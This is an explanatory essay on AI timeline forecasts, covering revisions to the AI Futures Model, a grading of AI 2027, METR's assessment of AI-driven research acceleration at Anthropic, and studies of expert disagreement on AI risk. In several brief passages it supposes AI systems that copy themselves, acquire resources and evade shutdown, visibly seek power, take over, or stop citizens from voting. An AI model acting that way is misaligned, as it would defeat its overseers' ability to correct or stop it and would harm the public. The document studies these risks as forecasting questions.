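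The five-year figure depends on which versions you compare. The old method gave September 2028 with an exponential trend, which shortens the delay to three and a quarter years. Lifland's forecast also moved less than the model's, because he had never fully trusted the model. He said 2030 when the old model's second method gave December 2028.

Other forecasts have moved just as far when a missing part was added to the model. In 2020 Cotra used an approach called Bio Anchors, which forecasts AGI by comparing the computation it would need with what the human brain does. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's 2023 version added AI's contribution to its own development, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

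A model's structure isn't always the biggest influence on its forecast, though. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its AC dates more than a year earlier based on new data and inputs, without rebuilding its model again.

### One curve, two explanations

Kokotajlo's December experiment is a cleaner test because he changed only the trend. Replacing the superexponential with an exponential moved his AC date from 2029 to 2034, and using a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030.

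The 2029 and 2030 results are close, but they rest on different explanations of why horizons had been growing faster since 2024. One is that AI was entering the steep part of a superexponential, and the other is that the trend had switched to a faster exponential. Kokotajlo thought the first was less likely, partly because scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth. He suspected that companies had started spending much more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that they couldn't keep increasing that spending at the same rate. In that case the four-month doubling time might not last either, and the date would move back towards 2034.

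So he had three dates to choose from, and the choice depended on what explained about two years of data. He could not have settled that by entering a wider range for the doubling time.

### How to test for this

Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the forecast. The extrapolation from 15 minutes to ten years takes 37 months, and starting from 30 minutes instead shortens this by one month. If the first doubling takes nine months, the top of the forecasters' range, the total doubles to 74 months. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the total is 51 months. The original simulation drew the first doubling time at random but fixed the 10% reduction, so its spread of results left out uncertainty about one of the inputs that mattered most. Lifland added that uncertainty in a later version.

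Some inputs have to change together. Switching to an exponential adds 36 months to the 37-month forecast, and lowering the required horizon from ten years to 1.5 months takes off eight. Making both changes gives 45 months, rather than the roughly 65 you would get by adding their separate effects, because a lower requirement saves far more time when the doublings don't get shorter. The forecaster's two choices may also be connected. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his required horizon fixed when he tried the exponential, since a different trend changed how he interpreted long horizons.

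Measured inputs need testing too. METR treats the time a human takes on each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If ten doublings of four months each remain, an error of that size shifts the forecast date by about five months, and a 10% change in the doubling time shifts it by four.

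The measurements are even less precise for frontier models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart.

Varying the inputs can't show whether the model is tracking the right thing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside two AI companies. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were constant, a forecaster could easily correct for it by requiring a benchmark horizon 33 times as long for a superhuman coder (SC), which is about five more doublings. But Naam finds that the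 gap is growing, so the benchmark's doubling time would also be wrong for real work.

To test how much a model's structure matters, a forecaster has to swap it for another one. With Lifland's inputs, one of the two original methods gave August 2027 and the other gave December 2028, a 16-month difference due to the method alone. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of forecasting the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full AI Futures Model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched a recent estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. When they also required the runs to match an estimate for May, the dates moved later, because the two estimates together implied that AI's contribution had been growing more slowly.

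This kind of test misses any factor that all the models leave out. titotal's list of omissions from the 2025 model included the supply of data, regulation, total investment and the number of talented researchers. For omissions they know about, forecasters can at least write down whether each one probably makes the date earlier or later, as Lifland did when he wrote that data shortages would make it later. But some omissions go unnoticed. The authors overlooked retraining time until August 2026, and they warned that there might be similar gaps.

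### When three methods agree

The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, seemed somewhat reassuring because time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all led to similar AC dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied.

The agreement between the methods is some evidence in their favor. If the revenue method had given 2035 and the uplift method 2027, at least one of the methods would have needed fixing. But each method only sets how capable an AC has to be. The rest of the model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same forecasts of chips and staff and the same assumptions about research whichever method is used.

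Suppose the three methods put an AC at 30, 32 and 34 points above today's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (these figures are invented). If the index rises by 15 points a year, the rate the authors used, the AC arrives in 24, 26 or 27 months. At 20 points a year, it arrives in 18, 19 or 20 months. The methods agree just as well at either rate, but if the true rate is 20, all three forecasts made with the authors' rate are at least six months too late.

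The shared part of the model also limits how much confidence a forecaster gains by averaging methods. Suppose it has a typical error of 12 months, and each method adds an independent error of 6 months. One method alone is then typically off by √(12² + 6²), or 13.4 months. Averaging all three reduces the error only to √(12² + 6²/3), or 12.5 months. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident, which seems about right.

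The inputs weren't fully independent either. The AI Futures Project admits that the authors may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs. Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift inputs.

Within three months, the authors had reason to doubt part of what the methods shared. In November, they estimated that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's August simulation, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

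A better check would avoid the shared equations, for example by extrapolating revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, around the end of 2031. This calculation is extremely crude and is about AGI rather than an AC, but it can't be affected by errors in how the AI Futures Model represents research.

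### Does such a model only restate its authors' beliefs?

titotal's broadest objection was that the model turned guesses into something that looked like research. Before anyone makes life decisions based on a model, titotal wants it to have strong theoretical support or a record of matching data, and thinks this one had neither.

The history of *AI 2027* gives the objection some support. According to Kokotajlo, the team had formed its views on timelines and mostly finished the story before METR published its trend. The trend therefore can't have been the original reason for the dates, even though the time-horizon method was built around it.

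The authors answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. A student who starts law school without thinking about AI is implicitly assuming that AGI is far away. titotal recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors mostly agree, but they point out that "extreme uncertainty" is hard to act on without numbers. It could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to the short timelines of people who work at AI companies, and these would lead to very different plans.

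The critique shows the value of making such forecasts explicit. titotal could find the impossible figure for 2022 because the code was public, and nobody could have found the nine-month error if the forecast had been only a hunch. Explicit steps also helped Kokotajlo when he read Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step estimate. He thought the result was far too low, and in the details he found what he considered a huge overestimate of the cost of running transformative AI, which the two sides could then argue about directly.

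Critics can check a model's code, its fit to past data and whether its parts contradict one another, but they can't test every belief written into it. Lifland and Jurkovic differed most on the horizon an SC needs, and nobody can check whether that is six weeks or ten years until an SC exists.

This model's successor changed Kokotajlo's mind, which a model that only restated his beliefs could not have done. In December 2025 he noticed that the new model conflicted with his intuition that events would unfold much as in *AI 2027* but a year or two later. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and adopted longer timelines. Eleven months later he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

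## How have the models' forecasts compared with events?

The Full Takeoff Model is the oldest of the growth models and the hardest to check, because Davidson's best-guess inputs gave a date of about 2040 for AI that can do every cognitive task. But one input already looks too low. Davidson assumed in 2023 that software efficiency grows by about 31% a year, while Ho and Whitfill's later estimate for OpenAI works out at roughly threefold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow by nearly 0.9 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, and would cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude in under five years instead of eight, even without help from AI. Faster software progress also brings the 2040 date forward, as does a lower estimate of the computation AGI needs.

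### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it makes numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expressed each result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, and OpenAI's actual valuation reached that level by October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so the multiplier is roughly a third.

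| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising during 2025 | Behind the story |
| Growth in computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

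Progress was about 65% as fast as in the story when averaged by category. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these were worse measures.

The result for time horizons depends on which forecast you check. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the widely shared graph, which contained an error. The research speed-up was behind the forecast mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping research in early 2025, so part of the miss came from the forecast's starting point.

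Other forecasters made similar mistakes about coding. Respondents to a 2025 survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. They did worse on revenue, predicting about half of what the leading AI companies earned.

Applying a pace multiplier also shifts the scenario's later dates. In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts throughout 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected chips and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

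The forecasters later raised the 65% figure to about 75% as more data came in, and in August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%. That's a respectable record for a scenario many people thought absurdly fast. But the forecasters graded their own forecasts, and the first grading covered only 2025, before the AI in the scenario had done anything very dramatic.

### The shift in April 2026

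By April, coding agents were improving faster than the forecasters had expected. METR's updated time-horizon measurements showed a faster trend, and three newly tested models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) continued it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after release.

The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI research would be automated even sooner than the project expected. Besides moving the Automated Coder dates, its forecasters made their medians for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, about a year and a half earlier.

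Cotra was similarly surprised. In mid-January, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was noisy, but it implied that more than half of the doublings Cotra expected for the year had happened in under two months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

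Time horizons measure what AI can do on test tasks. METR needed information from inside a company to find out whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) describes what it found.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

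The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
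| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The confidence interval reflects noise in the scores but not the choice of method, which is why the third row reaches so much lower. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

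The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

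Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

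Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

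### What the result did to the AI Futures Model

METR's main estimate is that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old rate, which Lifland and colleagues calculated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI was making software improve 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, but the 1.7 figure applies to all progress, including the part that comes from more training computation. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of progress, it would have to improve about 2 to 2.4 times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.7 times its old rate.

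Kokotajlo's August simulation gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November.

Lifland and colleagues updated the model by discarding the runs that didn't match the new estimate and using the rest as a forecast. Each run starts with its own set of inputs, so the inputs that most often led to a match become more common among the remaining runs. Suppose the inputs make AI get better at research quickly in 1,000 of 10,000 runs and slowly in the other 9,000 (the numbers are invented). If 27% of the quick runs and 1% of the slow ones match the evidence, 270 quick runs and 90 slow ones remain. The chance of quick improvement rises from 10% to 75%, although no one has changed an equation or entered a new input.

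Among the surviving runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. In a typical run, AI's research taste matched the median human researcher's by September 2026, and further automation then sped up progress even more. A straight-line extrapolation of recent growth in research taste, without that extra automation, put SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.

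When runs also had to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because this removed many of the fastest-growing runs. In a run that went from 1.1 to 1.7 in six months, AI's extra contribution grew by a factor of seven, from 0.1 to 0.7. In one that went from 1.2 to 1.7, it grew by a factor of only 3.5. If both kept growing at those rates, the first would reach five times the normal rate of progress in about five more months, and the second in about eight.

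Filtering works well if the right combination of inputs is somewhere in the simulation. Even 360 remaining runs are enough to place the median fairly precisely, but they come from the edges of ranges the authors chose before seeing the evidence. If an equation is wrong, some runs will reach 1.7 for the wrong reason, and filtering will keep those too. The 1.7 figure also combines an uncertain measurement with a guess. Applying the same 80% to the figure for all developers would give only about 1.3.

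The modelers checked both the model's inputs and its structure for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates involved coding by AI that is close to becoming an Automated Coder. They did infer that each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have multiplied AI's help with research by more than it did before. The model could have missed this because its input values are wrong or because it lacks a mechanism that makes AI's help grow faster near full automation. The two explanations might fit the November figure equally well but give different dates for superintelligence.

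### From twice the progress to ten times the researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation assumes that AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress. That progress comes from software and training computation, and only software has sped up. If each normally supplies half, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If software supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

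Better software in turn requires both researchers and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a formula that multiplies their square roots, and that computation for experiments has stayed on trend. Researchers must therefore work four times as fast to make software improve twice as fast, and nine times as fast to make it improve three times as fast.

The last assumption is that good ideas become harder to find. Several months of fast progress have used up some of the easier improvements, so keeping up the same pace now takes more work. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

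The next table starts from a case where progress is doubled, half of it comes from software, and researchers and computation have equal weight. It then changes one assumption at a time, leaving out the last adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption changed | Software must improve | Researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times as fast | 9 times as fast |
| AI has raised overall progress by 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
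| AI has raised overall progress by 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Software normally supplies two-thirds of progress | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Researchers supply two-thirds of research input | 3 times | 5.2 times |
| Researchers supply one-third of research input | 3 times | 27 times |

The last row uses Ho and Whitfill's weight for computation. The result is so extreme that either computation matters less than they think or something besides AI labour has helped speed up progress.

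Making researchers ten times faster would also achieve much more than having ten times as many, because the additional people would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares the speedup to each researcher getting ten days for every day that passes outside.

Anthropic's employees reported an even larger speed-up of about 12 times, but METR treated their answers as very loose evidence because they came from informal Slack polls. Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone sped researchers up more than twofold. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed. Kwa's result makes a large speed-up more plausible, but it does not show one near tenfold.

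In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt thought even a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely. The full title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that this would "radically shorten my timelines."

### The revised forecasts

In August, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was January 2030. The November forecast was that an SAR, a later milestone, would arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This moved his dates more than two years earlier in three months. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They said that many things had influenced them, but that METR's assessment had influenced them most.

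They did not rely only on the filtered model, which had just failed a test. They also tried several simpler methods.

| What the method extends | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI has automated, and how fully | Late 2027 |
| The growing effect of each index point on AI's help with research | July or December 2027 |
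| A simple model by Davidson that assumes a software intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could easily be too late. But they also rely heavily on data from one company, and an error in that data could shift several of the dates in the same direction.

Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. That is compatible with Christiano's long-standing view that takeoff will be gradual.

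In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have expected a larger speedup, because AI companies had been saying much the same about their own research.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) finds strong support for an earlier date for the automation of AI research, but only moderate support for an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion requires three links: better AI must provide more research labour, more labour must increase total research effort despite limited chips, and more effort must produce better AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He thinks the second is somewhat stronger, because extra labour has apparently doubled the pace without hitting a computing bottleneck,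 though one could still appear later.

Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should become more confident about the third link. Progress did speed up, so if AI added little research effort, the existing effort must have produced more than expected. A sceptic about AI's contribution still has to explain why progress became easier and whether it will stay that way.

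### What else could explain the acceleration?

One possible explanation is a new training method that Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by comparing the two companies' public scores. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so Anthropic may only have been getting the same boost a year later.

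This would help explain why METR found a smaller acceleration across all developers. It also weakens the argument that AI must be responsible because the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, and nobody attributes it to AI agents doing research in 2024. METR may have had good evidence against this explanation, but if so, Anthropic redacted it.

A second possibility is that part of the acceleration was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at that point and found that the jump alone was not enough to explain the data, but that the data fitted well if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz agrees that a jump could explain the public models, but not the unreleased ones that METR added to the graph.

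Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he doubts how much of the acceleration was due to AI labour. METR ruled out faster growth in computation for training, but not in computation for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly gave its researchers more chips, since a company has good reason to do so when its researchers suddenly get more done. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computation multiplies overall progress by 1.24, even if AI gives researchers no additional help. Cotra's calculation assumes that this growth stayed on trend, so it would overstate how much faster the researchers had become if Anthropic did give them more chips.

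Tadepalli also finds the employees' own reports implausible. Under common assumptions, research progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, because they get in one another's way. Making every researcher seven times as fast would then help as much as having 49 times as many. If the reports were right, Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, and Tadepalli doubts that its staff would agree.

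OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would raise overall progress by 10–12%. But this estimate excludes the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, and the respondents worked at OpenAI, not Anthropic. The result is good evidence that people answer very differently when the question changes, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's true speed-up is near 1.3 times.

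Google DeepMind's recovery may also count against a large AI effect. Its Gemini 4 models have largely closed the gap with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models. Tadepalli argues that if the best internal AI gave its owner a decisive research advantage, a company with weaker internal models should have kept falling behind. However, DeepMind's unreleased models might still be behind those of its competitors.

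Tadepalli doubts that superintelligence must follow quickly, even if METR is right about AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from an SAR to TED-AI as mostly a continuation of the same progress. Many people with long timelines reject that assumption because they think AI will need data from fields where answers are hard to check and experience is slow to collect. METR examined progress towards automating AI research, so its findings should not change their minds about what comes afterwards.

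The explanations predict different things for 2027. If Anthropic got a single boost from a new training method, its scores should keep rising at about the current rate of 29 index points a year. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the rate itself should keep rising. But the tests may not show the difference clearly, because Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks behind AECI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

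## Does setting out a disagreement bring experts closer together?

People who disagree about why AI research has sped up can at least name results from 2027 that would favour one explanation over another. This might help them understand each other or agree on what evidence would count, but they might still give different answers. Researchers have tested how much such exercises narrow disagreement, but mostly disagreement about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, not about takeoff speed.

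### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about that chance. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that could settle their dispute.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who in an earlier tournament had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this "concerned" group to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how much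 experts in general disagree.

The participants argued on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the most promising and spent about an hour on each of four questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

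By the end of the project, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Much of this small convergence was a response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so these three might well have lowered their forecasts without the project.

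The two groups understood each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other side's arguments closely matched what that side had written. Concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, and a few participants still felt misunderstood. Nobody tested the participants at the start, so it is also unclear how much of this understanding came from the project.

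Scholars who try this method on other subjects don't often give up their positions either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said beliefs had changed, 24% said beliefs had not changed, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group had learned when each theory held. That kind of compromise is harder to reach in a forecast, because a catastrophe either happens by 2100 or doesn't.

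### How much is an answer worth?

To compare cruxes, the institute scores each one by its value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. The score uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%:

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The value of a question is the forecaster's entropy today minus their average entropy once they know the answer, with each answer weighted by how likely they think it is. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and gives a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI gains that ability, they will raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if not, they will lower it to 15.7%. With natural logarithms, their entropy falls from 0.500 to an average of 0.490, so learning the answer removes about 2% of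 their uncertainty on average.

That would have made it one of the better questions for the concerned group. Each participant also had a question from which they would learn the most. At the median, that question removed about 5% of a concerned participant's uncertainty and almost 10% of a sceptic's.

The next table gives the groups' median forecasts for some of the events. Before the groups considered any of these events, the concerned group's median forecast for catastrophe was 25% and the sceptical group's was 0.1%.

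| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The compute needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
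| The median superforecaster gives extinction at least a 5% chance | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a single year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |

Of the questions about 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds (alignment researchers for the concerned group, superforecasters for the sceptics). This is reasonable to watch for, since such people would presumably have a reason for changing their minds, but it doesn't identify that reason. Otherwise, the two groups' top five questions had nothing in common. The concerned group cared most about progress on alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI that had visibly tried to gain power.

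Faster US growth, a common subject in arguments about AI, had no value as evidence about the risk for the median member of either group. Many participants didn't think growth had much to do with the risk, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown by 4% a year in the past.

### When an answer closes the gap

A question can be informative without reducing disagreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer would change the disagreement between every possible pair of opponents. The METR question in the first row was the most promising for 49 of the 121 pairs, more than any other question. They illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

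| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe today | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave METR a 15% chance of finding the abilities, and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a probability of about 22%. Weighting the gaps with and without this finding by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than today's. On their logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement a whole set of cruxes would explain.

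Even the one-point narrowing depends on whose probabilities you use. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because anyone who expected that should lower their forecast now. With Yael's 31.5% probability that METR will find something, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The expected gap narrows only because Blake thinks METR is less likely to find anything.

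In an invented example, expert A gives a 60% chance that takeoff will last less than a year, and expert B gives 20%. Both give a 50% chance that AI will double the pace of AI research next year without extra chips.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| The pace doubles | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| It does not | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

Both experts should care about the result, because it would remove about 7% of A's uncertainty and 15% of B's, which is a lot by the institute's standards. They also agree on which way it should move their estimates, but their estimates will be exactly as far apart afterwards, whatever the result.

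If two people disagree on a forecast but give some other event the same probability, learning whether that event happened won't, on average, narrow the gap between their forecasts. A good crux is an event whose probability they dispute, though they agree on its implications for the forecast. Suppose A forecasts 60% and B forecasts 20%, and both would move to 90% if the other event happened and to 10% if it didn't. A must then think the event 62.5% likely and B 12.5%, and they will agree completely once they know whether it happened.

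The question about alignment researchers in the earlier table fails this test badly. The concerned group would be much less worried if those researchers halved their estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One sceptic said the researchers' thinking was so different from their own that a change of mind by the researchers might not be a reason to follow them. Both groups expected the researchers not to change their minds, so the most likely result was that concerned participants would become slightly more worried and move further from the sceptics.

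Participants only partly agreed on how to interpret evidence. Most thought the abilities described in the METR question would be a bad sign, but some in the concerned group would have been reassured that testers had caught them in time. People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI might imagine a system fighting a government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic might imagine one that barely meets the question's criteria.

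### Finding better questions

The institute also asked experts individually for good questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. A conditional tree is a small Bayesian network that leads from nearer events to a distant outcome, here human extinction caused by AI before 2100.

Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then usually asked them to name an event that they thought at least 10% likely by about 2030 and that would make them much more worried. Assuming that event had happened, they named another by 2050 that would worry them even more, and then another by 2070, revising their extinction forecast at every step. Anyone whose answers led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

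Staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One interviewee's worry about AI taking over public administration became a list of tests, such as whether AI systems would stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each event would change their forecasts of extinction.

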